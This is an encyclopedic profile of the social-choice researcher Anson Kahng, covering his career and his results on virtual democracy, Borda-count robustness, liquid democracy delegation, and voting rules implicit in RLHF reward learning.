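# Anson Kahng: career and research on voting, delegation and preference aggregation

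## Education, appointments and field of research

Anson Kahng is an assistant professor of computer science and data science at the University of Rochester. He works in computational social choice, which uses the tools of computer science to study methods for turning individual preferences into a collective decision. He is best known for research on virtual democracy, in which models of people's preferences vote on their behalf, and liquid democracy, in which a voter either votes or passes the vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. Most of his papers prove theorems about voting and related problems. A smaller number report studies with people, and a 2026 paper deals with language models.

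### Career

According to his CV, Kahng received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harvard in May 2016. He wrote his undergraduate thesis, *Timing Objectives in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, under the computer scientist David Parkes. A kidney exchange lets patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. In the dynamic version, patients and donors arrive over time, so the operator must decide whether to match the current pairs or wait for better matches. Parkes came to such problems from auction design, the subject of his doctorate. He has been dean of Harvard's engineering school since October 2023, according to his résumé (Parkes, 2026).

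Kahng moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in August 2016 for a doctorate under Ariel Procaccia, and finished it in August 2021. He spent the summer of 2019 at Microsoft Research in New York, where David Pennock and Rupert Freeman supervised his work on elections with several winners and on pari-mutuel betting, in which the winning bettors share the pool of stakes. The election half of that internship led to a 2020 paper with both supervisors and then to a chapter of his thesis. (An earlier internship, at Google in 2014, had concerned data-centre repairs.)

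In August 2021, Procaccia (2021) announced in *Anson Kahng to join the University of Rochester* that Kahng, his student, had accepted a tenure-track post there and would first spend a year as a postdoctoral fellow in Toronto. Nisarg Shah supervised him during the fellowship. Procaccia expected Kahng to start at Rochester in the fall of 2022, but Kahng's CV and the University of Rochester's *Anson Kahng* page both give July 2022. Kahng holds the post jointly in the computer science department and the Goergen Institute for Data Science.

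### Rankings and voting rules

In his doctoral thesis, *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, Kahng (2021) briefly describes the field. In its most familiar setting, every voter ranks the options from best to worst, and a voting rule turns those rankings into a winner or a collective ranking. Computer scientists study how long a computer needs to find the outcome, how close a fast method can come when the exact answer takes too long, and how badly a rule can perform in the worst case.

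The Borda count, the most important voting rule for Kahng's work, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, then ranks the options by total points. Suppose one voter ranks three options a > b > c and another ranks them b > c > a. The first ballot gives 2 points to a and 1 to b, and the second gives 2 to b and 1 to c. Option b wins with 3 points, followed by a with 2 and c with 1.

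Pairwise majority compares two options by how many voters rank one above the other. On the same two ballots, both voters rank b above c, but they split evenly between a and b, so this method cannot separate a from b. The Borda count puts b ahead because it also depends on how many places apart the options are. The second voter ranks a two places below b, while the first ranks b only one place below a.

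With five voters the two methods can contradict each other.

| Ballots | Borda points for a, b, c | Majority between a and b |
|---|---|---|
| One a > b > c, one b > c > a | 2, 3, 1 | Tie |
| Three a > b > c, two b > c > a | 6, 7, 2 | a, by 3 to 2 |
| Three a > b > c, two b > a > c | 8, 7, 0 | a, by 3 to 2 |

In the second election, most voters prefer a to b, but b wins the Borda count. In the third, the two minority voters have moved a from last place to second, and a now wins, even though no voter has changed their order of a and b. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the collective order of two options depends only on how voters order those two. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with three or more options, every deterministic rule that respects unanimous preferences and does not simply obey one voter violates this property for some set of rankings.

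The same two elections also show why voters might lie. If the two minority voters' honest ranking is b > a > c, reporting it elects a, but they can elect b by ranking a last. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under every deterministic rule for three or more candidates, again except dictatorship, some voter in some election gains by misreporting their ranking.

Pairwise majority also has a defect, known as Condorcet's paradox. Adding a third ballot, c > a > b, to the original pair makes a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others. Since every rule fails in some cases, Kahng treats the choice of rule as dependent on its use, and in much of his research he takes a particular use and asks which failures matter there.

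### The doctoral thesis

Kahng organises the thesis around two questions: what computer science can do for democracy, and what democracy can do for computer science. Three chapters on the first question cover liquid democracy, participatory budgeting (in which residents vote on how to spend public money), and elections that choose several winners.

Cities often run participatory budgeting district by district, with each district spending its own share of the money. A large project that would benefit everyone may then be too expensive for any single district. A citywide vote can pay for such projects, but it may leave one district with nothing its residents wanted. Kahng and his co-authors propose guaranteeing every district at least as much utility (a number for how much a person values an option) as it would have got from a separate election with its own share. Finding the best citywide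 plan under this guarantee is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient exact method and doubt that one exists. Kahng and his co-authors therefore offer two alternatives. The first is a lottery over plans with the highest total utility, which an algorithm can construct efficiently. It meets the guarantee on average, but a district may get less from the plan that is drawn. The second is a single plan that almost meets the guarantee but may exceed the budget by a small constant factor.

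The chapter on elections with several winners grew out of the Microsoft internship. Voters mark the candidates they approve of, and the number of winners is not fixed in advance. A voter's satisfaction is the number of candidates they approved who win plus the number they did not approve who lose. The aim is to give groups of voters proportional influence. For example, two-thirds of the voters should control about two-thirds of the decisions if they agree on enough candidates.

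Kahng works through a case with twelve voters and three candidates. Five voters approve all three candidates, three approve only the first two, and four approve nobody. The eight voters who agree on the first two candidates make up two-thirds of the electorate, so their average satisfaction should reach 2. He then applies a randomised rule that decides on each candidate separately, with a probability of winning equal to the candidate's share of approval. The first two candidates each win with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 5/12. The five voters who approve everyone have an expected satisfaction of 21/12, and the other three have 23/12. The average over the eight is 29/16, which is 29/32 of the target. Kahng proves that the rule always achieves at least 29/32 of the target, and the example shows that this bound cannot be improved for this rule. Voters also have no reason to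 lie, because the decision on one candidate does not affect the others. He leaves open whether another randomised rule could do better.

The second half of the thesis covers problems with no agreed quantity for a computer to maximise. Engineers cannot tell a program to find the most ethical decision the way they can tell it to find the shortest route, because people disagree about what is most ethical. Kahng proposes asking the people concerned and combining their answers in a principled way, as in virtual democracy.

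The other is peer ranking, where colleagues or job applicants rank each other and each has a motive to push rivals down. An impartial rule removes the motive, because nothing a participant reports can affect that participant's own position. To do this, it discards information, and one simple version ignores three-quarters of the comparisons on average. Kahng and his colleagues tested the effect on accuracy with online workers, 50 in each of two groups, who wrote advice for newcomers, compared one another's pieces and competed for bonuses. An ordinary rule produced a ranking that agreed 96.6% with the judgments of workers who had no stake in the result, while the best impartial rule reached 88.8%, so in this experiment impartiality reduced accuracy more than self-interest did. Part of the gap may come from effort, since workers under the impartial rule were more likely to think their effort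 made no difference to their rank.

In the conclusion of his thesis, Kahng calls the work "not yet implementable in the real world". To prove theorems he has to assume a definite model of behaviour, but real people are often irrational or do not know how much they value each option. He also lists limits of the field as a whole, which takes the options as given, allows voters to express themselves only in fixed formats, and assumes that nobody's preferences change along the way. The last assumption rules out deliberation, in which people change their minds by talking to each other, and he says he particularly wants to study this.

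### Collaborators

Procaccia is Kahng's most frequent co-author. They worked together on eleven of the twenty separate projects on Kahng's CV, all eleven first published between 2017 and 2021. Procaccia's own doctorate was on computational voting theory (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2008, according to COMSOC Community's thesis list). He is now at Harvard, and in the Harvard SEAS interview *Can AI strengthen democracy and improve collective decision-making* he says his method is to define fairness precisely and then build algorithms that deliver it. His examples are choosing members for citizens' assemblies and a website that helps flatmates divide the rent. Kahng's chapter on district budgets takes the same approach.

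Kahng credits an earlier framework for automating ethical decisions, whose lead author was Ritesh Noothigattu, as the basis of his own work on virtual democracy. Min Kyung Lee brought expertise in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and experience computer systems, and was first author of a study with a food charity that presented virtual democracy to the people it would affect. Noothigattu, Lee and Alexandros Psomas co-wrote both that study and the main theoretical paper on virtual democracy. The theoretical paper, like most of Kahng's papers, lists its authors alphabetically, so the order of names does not show who contributed what.

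Shah, Kahng's supervisor at Toronto, also completed his doctorate under Procaccia at Carnegie Mellon, in 2016, the year Kahng arrived. The two have published together on a weakness of ranked ballots, which show that a voter prefers one option to another but not how strongly. Paul Gölz, who worked with Kahng on liquid democracy, and Gerdus Benadè, a co-author of Kahng's first paper, were also Procaccia's doctoral students.

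### Teaching and service

At Rochester, Kahng has taught an introduction to statistics for computing students and a course on algorithmic game theory, which studies systems whose participants act in their own interest. His CV lists two doctoral students, Joseph Saber and Alina Chadwick. Saber and the undergraduate Matthew Iceland co-wrote a 2024 paper on ranked choice voting with him, and Chadwick is a co-author of the 2026 paper on language models. A few of his papers are not about voting, including one on clustering images of cell structures and one on computer memory.

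From September 2020 to May 2022, Kahng and Gölz led the civic participation working group of EAAMO Bridges, a research network formerly called Mechanism Design for Social Good. He has served as an area chair, a senior role in choosing papers, for the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In fall 2024, he sat on a Rochester committee that designed an undergraduate course, "AI for All".

### Public statements on AI

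Kahng has made few public remarks on AI, and they stay close to his research. His main point is that the relationship between computer science and democracy runs in both directions. He opens his thesis with this claim, and it appears again in the University of Rochester's *New Faculty 2022-2023* profile. In the thesis he places virtual democracy near participatory AI, the effort to bring human values into the design of machine learning systems. In its introduction he also holds social networks partly responsible for declining trust in democracy, through echo chambers, polarisation and fake news.

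He does not appear to have given press interviews or made public statements on AI risk, and none of the talks on his CV has the subject in its title. He has spoken most often about virtual democracy. He gave talks on its statistical foundations at five venues between 2019 and 2022, and in May 2024 he gave a talk titled "Automating Ethical Decision-Making with Virtual Democracy" at Brown University's theory seminar. In an earlier talk, *Putting Ethical AI to the Vote*, Procaccia had presented the same framework as a way to design ethical AI.

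## Mathematical results on automated decisions

### From one summary model to separate voters

Virtual democracy automates decisions that would otherwise need a vote each time. People first compare pairs of options in example cases, and a learning algorithm fits a preference model to each person's answers. When a real case arises, the models predict how each person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predictions.

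In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), presented at a conference in 2018, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a voting-based system for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed and which must hit one group of people or another. The data came from the website Moral Machine, where 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes. Each outcome has features such as the number of victims, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. The model of a person's preferences gives each feature a weight and scores an outcome by the weighted sum of its features, with some random variation.

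Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of all 1.3 million models into one summary model, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult each one. They proved that, on ballots generated by such a model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first under a very wide class of voting rules, which makes the choice among them irrelevant. The class includes every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse for moving up a ballot. The Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

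In 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same option as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how well averaging preserved the individual models' collective choice, not how well the models predicted real people. Each person had answered only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. Averaging may also be unfair to minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) identified conditions under which it lets the majority group win every time.

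In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) dropped the summary model. Their application, a food charity's choice of where to send donations, had few voters and did not need split-second answers, so they could predict a separate ballot for each voter. Voting rules can produce different results from the same set of ballots, so someone has to choose a rule. Because the predicted ballots contain errors, Kahng and his co-authors asked which rules are likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

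### A model of prediction errors

To answer this, Kahng and colleagues needed a description of how predictions go wrong. They used the Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. If a voter's true ranking is σ*, the probability of predicting the ranking σ is

Pr[σ | σ*] = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z

Here d(σ, σ*) is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. The prediction is almost always right when φ is near 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ is 1. If a voter's true ranking is a > b > c and φ is 0.5, the correct prediction has a probability of 38%. Each of the two rankings with one wrong pair has a probability of 19%, each of the two with two wrong pairs has 9.5%, and the full reversal has just under 5%.

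Researchers had usually applied the Mallows model to people who misjudge a single correct ranking, and it often fitted badly. Kahng and colleagues argue that it suits virtual democracy better, because preference models learn from pairwise comparisons and make their errors on pairs. The Mallows model is equivalent to a procedure that puts each pair in the correct order with probability 1/(1 + φ) and starts again if the results contain a cycle.

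The next step was to connect φ to something measurable. In the food charity's system, the models predicted about 90% of pairwise comparisons correctly. If that figure described options next to each other in a voter's ranking, φ would be 1/9, and the models would almost never misorder two options 30 places apart. The team wanted a less optimistic assumption. They therefore treated the measured accuracy β as the chance of correctly ordering a voter's first option and the option in position κ, which gives

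β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1))

With κ = 5, an accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to a φ of about 0.5. Nobody knows the right κ for a real system, and Kahng and colleagues say the assumption is "not meant to be realistic", so they prove their main result for every κ. They also give every voter the same φ, although a model fitted to fewer answers would presumably make more mistakes.

### Two theorems and a simulation

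Theorem 1 shows that the Borda count is robust when average scores are far enough apart. For any accuracy β above one half and any ε above 0, there is a constant T such that, if one option's true Borda score per voter exceeds another's by at least 2Tκ log κ, the predicted ballots put the two in the correct order with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where n is the number of voters. The chance of a mistake therefore shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

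The proof first shows that, on a single ballot, the probability that an option moves s or more places in a given direction is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), so long moves are rare. Reversing a large gap in average scores would require long moves in the same direction on many ballots, which is extremely unlikely when errors are independent.

Theorem 2 concerns rules, such as those of Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze, that return the ranking implied by pairwise majorities when those majorities contain no cycle. For every φ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of options above two, Kahng and colleagues construct an electorate in which every majority is large, yet the predicted ballots very probably produce a different ranking. This failure becomes more likely as the number of voters grows.

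The two kinds of rule differ because swapping two neighbouring options in a voter's ranking changes each option's Borda score by only one point, while in a majority comparison between them it moves a whole vote from one to the other. If most of an option's supporters rank it just ahead of its rival, and most of its opponents rank it far behind, these errors mainly take votes away from that option.

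Theorem 1 leaves T unspecified, and its guarantee can be weak for small elections. With 100 voters and φ = 0.5, the bound used in the proof is uninformative unless average scores differ by at least about 13 points, but with ten options the largest possible difference is 9. Kahng and colleagues therefore simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 options, for values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew the true ballots around one common ranking, or around two opposite rankings in different proportions, then added noise and measured how often the Borda count reversed the order of two options.

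With one common ranking, there were no reversals for φ up to 0.3, and the error rate stayed below 1% at 0.4. At 0.9, options with nearly equal scores came out in an almost random order. Errors were more common in divided electorates. With φ = 0.4 and an even split between opposite rankings, the error rate for the closest options reached roughly 40%. In every setting, the error rate fell quickly as the true score gap grew. The simulations measure the robustness of the Borda count but don't compare it with other rules, since no majority rule was run on the same elections.

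### A worked example

A smaller version of the electorate behind Theorem 2 has 100 voters, ten options and φ = 0.5. Fifty-five voters rank x first and y second, and the other 45 rank y first and x last. All 100 rank the remaining eight options in the same order.

In the first group, x and y are neighbours, so each predicted ballot swaps them with probability 1/3. In the second group, they are nine places apart, and the probability of a swap is 0.8%. On average, x loses about 18 of its 55 votes from the first group and gains less than one from the second.

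| | True ballots: x, y | Predicted ballots, on average: x, y |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer each option | 55, 45 | 37, 63 |
| Borda points | 495, 845 | 485, 765 |

The majority is wrong in almost every draw of the predicted ballots. Under these assumptions, noise would reverse even a true majority of 74 to 26 more often than not. The Borda count ranks y first on both sets of ballots, as expected from the argument for its robustness.

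However, the Borda count reliably elects y by overriding a true majority. More than half of the voters rank x first, but x finishes fifth in the Borda ranking of the true ballots. It would need more than 90 first places out of 100 to overtake y.

With different group sizes, majority rule can preserve the true result more reliably than the Borda count. If 91 voters belong to the first group and 9 to the second, x wins the true Borda count by 819 points to 809. On the predicted ballots, x and y are about equally likely to lead the Borda count, but the majority for x is large enough to survive, at about 61 to 39. This is consistent with both theorems. Theorem 1 applies only to large gaps in Borda scores, and the gap here is a tenth of a point per voter. Theorem 2 shows that majority rules fail in some electorates, not that they fail in all of them.

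Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the two results are "not directly comparable", because one measures gaps in points and the other in votes. They still conclude that Borda scores are inherently more robust to random errors, and the reasoning about neighbouring swaps supports this. But robustness only compares a rule's output with its own output on better data, so a rule that always ranked the options alphabetically would be perfectly robust. The theorems are therefore a good reason to prefer the Borda count if it was already an acceptable way to settle the decision, but they do little to show that it is acceptable. The team also had a practical reason for using it in the charity's system, which is that staff can see why an option scored well from its average position on the predicted ballots.

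### Errors that voters share

Both theorems assume that errors are independent across voters, so a mistake about one voter does not change the probability of a mistake about another. The proof of Theorem 1 uses this assumption to multiply the voters' error probabilities together, and the exponential guarantee depends on it.

Real preference models can fail together because they usually rely on the same features and learning method. If the features omit something that most voters care about, many models will err in the same direction on the same option. Adding voters does not remove such errors. If a shared flaw reverses the order of two options in 5% of decisions, the system gets at least those 5% wrong whether it has 50 voters or 5,000.

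Noothigattu and colleagues discuss a later method that assumes all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so each person's model also learns from everyone else's answers. This method predicted the Moral Machine comparisons more accurately, but it also correlates the models, so their errors may cancel out less when the predicted ballots are combined.

Correlated errors do not always favour the same rule. In the worked example, suppose that the 55 models in the first group all make the same error in any given draw. They then swap x and y together in a third of draws, and the correct majority for x survives in the other two-thirds, whereas independent errors almost always destroyed it. The Borda count gets slightly worse, now putting x ahead of y in about 2% of draws.

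In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026), Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues studied models that fill in missing votes on online deliberation platforms, where nobody has time to judge every proposal. Models with similar accuracy on individual votes differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of agreement and conflict. A single accuracy figure, such as 0.9, may therefore be compatible with quite different collective results.

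*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a related problem in using language models to imitate voters in three US presidential elections. The researchers ran the model several times for each voter and took the majority answer. Improving the predicted probability for one voter then changes the group's result only if that probability crosses 50%, and the result then shifts by a whole vote. Averaging the predicted probabilities avoids this jump.

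### Voting rules in language model training

The choice of voting rule also arises when developers train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their judgments into one ranking.

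Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the standard method of learning rewards from preferences ranks responses by Borda count. The method assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. In the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The actual rate is a rescaled Borda score, and the predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking by reward matches ranking by Borda count. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that each response's reward can be set independently.

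They illustrated the consequences with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about topics other than Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The comparisons record that preference but not how much the information matters to the students who need it, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The team also showed that people giving feedback can have a reason to misreport their preferences. As a partial remedy, they proposed learning a range of possible scores for each response, which shows where people disagree.

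The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation of this mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Procaccia is an author of the survey, but Kahng is not. According to the survey, many developers first reduce conflicting judgments on each pair to a majority vote. This changes the implied rule from the Borda count to Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Theorem 2 covers Copeland's method, so a routine step in preparing data can replace a rule that Kahng and his co-authors found robust with one that they did not find robust. However, their theorems do not automatically apply to RLHF, because they assume a noisy but complete ranking from every voter, while an RLHF dataset contains scattered comparisons from many people.

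The survey also covers a weakness of the Borda count that matters more for text than for food donations. A language model can easily produce many versions of the same answer, and these near-copies can change which answer wins. In the earlier election, with three ballots of a > b > c and two of b > c > a, b won under the Borda count, but a would win without c. Option c comes directly after b on every ballot, as a slightly worse paraphrase of b might. In 2025, Procaccia and two co-authors proved that standard reward learning has this problem. They proposed giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, which requires the designer to decide when two responses count as close.

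Even the Borda count's guarantees can fail in practical reward models. These models score all responses with one formula, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second, which the Borda count never does.

They also report a result that favours majority comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in pairwise comparisons. Under a standard model of noisy choices, it has the lowest possible worst-case loss of total utility, apart from minor terms, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. The worst case for Borda-style reward learning is at least about twice as bad when people's choices are nearly noise-free. Kahng and colleagues preferred the Borda count because it resists prediction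 errors, so the better rule depends on whether a designer is more concerned about those errors or about worst-case loss of utility.

Other work treats this choice as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) presents training objectives as implicit voting rules that have the classical problems of voting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) characterises rules that remove the incentive to misreport. Its main example is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Feffer and colleagues had discussed the same rule as an alternative to averaging the Moral Machine models.

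### Fairness when resources are limited

Kahng's other theoretical paper on automated decisions, *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning* (2019), written with Gölz and Procaccia, studies equalized odds, a fairness standard for algorithms that classify people. For loans, the standard requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, and likewise for applicants who would default. The paper fixes the number of loans and tests the standard against three axioms of fair division. Resource monotonicity, under which extra loans never leave anyone worse off, can be combined with equalized odds without further loss of efficiency, measured by the number of loans that go to people who repay. Consistency requires that if some applicants leave with their shares, everyone else's shares stay the same. The only way to satisfy both consistency and equalized odds is to give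 every applicant an equal chance, which makes the predictions useless. Population monotonicity requires that nobody loses when another applicant withdraws and leaves their share behind. Combining it with equalized odds can cause an arbitrarily large loss of efficiency. On credit data for 174,047 people, equalized odds alone reduced efficiency by less than 3.5%, but adding population monotonicity brought efficiency close to that of giving everyone an equal chance. One NeurIPS reviewer (2019) called the test arguably "doomed to begin with", and Gölz and his co-authors call the conflict with consistency unsurprising, since equalized odds depends on who else is in the pool. The conflict with population monotonicity matters more in practice, since a college might have to cut one student's financial aid because another student turned theirs down.

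## Mathematical results on delegation and ranked ballots

### Delegating to better-informed voters

*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021), first presented at a conference in 2018, shows mathematically that delegation can make a group less accurate even if every vote moves to someone better informed. The paper examines the usual argument for liquid democracy, which is that decisions should improve when people who know little about an issue can pass their votes to people who know more.

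Their model has two options, one of which is correct. A voter's competence is their probability of voting correctly, and voters err independently. Voters are connected by a social network and may delegate only to acquaintances whose competence exceeds their own by some fixed amount. Whoever votes also casts every vote passed to them, and the majority decides. Real voters sometimes delegate to people who know less than they do. The model excludes this, which favours delegation and so makes a negative result more convincing.

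A delegation mechanism is a procedure, possibly random, that determines who delegates to whom. Its gain on a network is the probability of a correct decision with delegation minus the probability under direct voting. Kahng and his co-authors ask for two properties:

- **Positive gain:** for some fixed γ above 0, and for every large enough number of voters, there is at least one network on which the gain is γ or more.
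- **Do no harm:** for any ε above 0, the loss is at most ε on every network with enough voters.

Positive gain is a weak requirement that rules out little besides direct voting. The "do no harm" requirement is stricter because it applies to every large network, including very unusual ones.

Suppose that 101 people are each right with probability 0.6. A majority vote is right about 98% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80% of the time, the group is right only 80% of the time, even though the expert is more accurate than any of them. Adding voters widens the gap, because the majority's accuracy approaches 100% while the expert's stays at 80%.

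Kahng and colleagues proved that no local mechanism has both properties, even one that avoids this case by stopping people from delegating when they know only one better-informed person. In a local mechanism, each voter's choice depends only on who their acquaintances are and which of them are sufficiently more competent. Positive gain requires someone to delegate in some situation, say when k of a voter's m acquaintances are better informed, and a local mechanism must treat every voter in that situation the same way. One can therefore build a large network in which many voters share the same k experts, and add enough unconnected voters to make direct voting narrowly but reliably correct. If all k experts are wrong, the votes delegated to them reverse the result. This happens with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the experts' competence, regardless of the number of voters.

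The resulting loss never vanishes, but it can be small. It is 20% with one expert who is right 80% of the time, and 0.8% with three. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks, but it does not show that local delegation usually works badly.

The team's Greedy Cap mechanism avoids the problem by coordinating delegation centrally. It repeatedly finds the person whom the most remaining voters could delegate to, gives that person votes up to a cap, and removes everyone involved from further consideration. It has both properties if the cap rises with the number of voters n, but more slowly than √log n, and no voter is almost certain to be right or wrong. When direct voting is very likely to succeed, the cap keeps enough independent votes for delegation to succeed too. When the election is close, either many people delegate and average competence rises enough to matter, or few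 do and the result hardly changes.

The condition on competence is necessary. An electorate might have k voters who are always right, k − 1 who are always wrong, and two who are right with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Direct voting succeeds if at least one of those two is right, which has a probability of 7/9. If the less competent voter of the two delegates to the other, the probability falls to 2/3, even though nobody holds more than two votes.

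The cap is also restrictive, since √log n is only about 3.7 for a million voters. The theorem concerns growth rates and does not give a specific cap for an election of a given size, but it does not justify letting delegates hold thousands of votes.

### Naming several possible delegates

One such delegate was a linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party, which adopted a liquid democracy platform in 2010. *Der Spiegel* reported that he collected so many delegations that his vote "was like a decree". A formal cap on delegations might not solve the problem, since people can still privately agree to copy a popular member's ballot.

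Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, also cited as *The Fluid Dynamics of Liquid Democracy*, proposed a voluntary alternative. Voters who trust several people name all of them, and an algorithm picks one delegate for each voter to minimize the largest number of votes any one person holds. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. The approach addresses the concentration of power rather than accuracy, since it does not assume that any option is correct.

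To measure the benefit, the team modelled a platform that people join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability d and otherwise votes. In the simplest version, delegators choose at random among earlier members. If each names one person, the expected value of the largest number of votes held by any one of t members grows at least as fast as t^d. If each names two, the largest number is very likely to be within a constant of log₂ log t.

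With d = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Members | One option: expected votes held by the first member | Two options: log₂ log t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 113 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,128 | 3.8 |

When each newcomer names one possible delegate, a final delegate who already holds many votes tends to gain more, because anyone who delegates to one of that delegate's contributors adds to the total. If newcomers name two, the algorithm can send each new vote to whichever final delegate holds fewer. A delegate with many votes then gains another only when both of a newcomer's options lead to delegates with many votes, which becomes rare as the totals grow.

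The advantage of two options depends on the algorithm choosing between them. When Gölz and colleagues simulated a random choice instead, the largest holding was about as big as with a single option. A third option helped only slightly. The advantage of two options persisted when newcomers moderately favoured popular members, but disappeared when the preference was very strong, because almost everyone then named the same person twice. The team could not test the model on real delegation data because the Pirate Party could not share its records for privacy reasons.

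Because log log t grows more slowly than √log t, the number of votes a delegate holds under one paper's two-option scheme would eventually satisfy the other paper's growth limit on Greedy Cap. The scheme might therefore also protect accuracy, provided that voters name people better informed than themselves.

In *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021) studied a system in which voters rank their possible delegates. The rankings save votes that would otherwise be lost when delegations form a cycle or end with someone who abstains. They also proved that no rule for choosing among delegation paths can have every desirable property.

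### The critique and the defence

Caragiannis and Micha (2019) extended the negative results in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*. They found cases where natural local mechanisms do much worse than both direct voting and giving every vote to one dictator. They also showed that finding the most accurate set of delegations is computationally hard.

Their other objection is to the assumption that votes should move only to better-informed people, since delegating to less informed voters can sometimes make the group more accurate. For example, if 101 people are each independently right with probability 0.4, their majority is right only about 2% of the time. If they all delegate to someone who is right 30% of the time, the group's accuracy rises to 30%. Majority voting magnifies the voters' tendency to be wrong, and concentrating the votes in one person removes that effect.

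Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), with Procaccia again among the authors, replied with *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, later retitled *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*. Their model has no fixed social network, so anyone may delegate to anyone. Competences come from a continuous probability distribution, and a voter's competence affects the chance of delegating or of receiving votes. The team proved that three kinds of behaviour satisfy probabilistic versions of both properties:

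- People delegate with a fixed probability, always to someone more competent.
- Less competent people delegate more often, but choose their delegates at random.
- People delegate with a fixed probability and tend to favour more competent delegates.

In each case, average competence rises by a fixed amount, while the largest number of votes held by one person becomes a negligible share of all votes. For the second and third kinds of behaviour, that number grows no faster than log n.

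The first kind produces the same random process as the one-option model of Gölz and his co-authors if members join in decreasing order of competence. The two papers evaluate that process differently. With a million members and d = 0.5, the first member holds about 1,128 votes on average. That is a lot of power for one person, but it is only 0.1% of the total, too little to undo the gain in accuracy.

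The defence is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem requires a network where a large share of voters depends on a few experts, and random choices across a whole population almost never produce one. Whether liquid democracy improves accuracy therefore depends largely on how concentrated real delegations are.

Recent work has not settled the question. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reviews theory and experiments and warns that liquid democracy may be less accurate than both direct and representative democracy. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) extends the two properties to voters whose errors are correlated. It also requires the properties to hold for each value of a signal, not just on average.

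### Delegation in crypto organisations

The best field evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online projects whose members vote with digital tokens. Hall and Miyazaki analysed 18 of them, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, members had delegated 17% of voting tokens, and delegations clustered on the most popular delegates. Smaller token holders were more likely to delegate, and voters who were more active received more delegations. Websites that help members find delegates raised delegation and voting rates.

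The clustering resembles the pattern that worried Kahng and his co-authors, although a low delegation rate limits the damage it can do. Participation was low even among delegates, whereas the models assume that everyone who receives votes casts them. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, an article on the findings, Hall recommends rewarding delegates for voting. He also advises against sorting lists of delegates by the votes they already hold, since this encourages clustering. Hall is an adviser to the crypto investor a16z crypto.

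There is also some evidence that members choose delegates sensibly. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd*, found that token holders in MakerDAO, an early and influential DAO, gave more votes to delegates who acted in their interest. Neither study can measure accuracy as the theorems define it, because the proposals have no known correct answer. Unlike the models, DAOs allocate votes by token rather than by person, so power is unequal before anyone delegates.

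### What rankings leave out

Much of Kahng's other theoretical work concerns the information missing from ranked ballots. Suppose one voter has a utility of 0.51 for a and 0.49 for b, while another has 0 for a and 1 for b. The first voter is nearly indifferent, but the ballots show only that one voter prefers a and the other prefers b, so they tie. Choosing a gives a total utility of 0.51, and choosing b gives 1.49.

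Distortion measures how much worse the outcome can be because of this missing information. For a given election, it is the total utility of the best option divided by that of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all utilities consistent with the ballots. If the rule chooses by lottery, the divisor is the expected total utility of its choice. A rule's distortion is the worst case over all elections with m options. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, since otherwise a few voters with enormous utilities could make the rankings almost useless.

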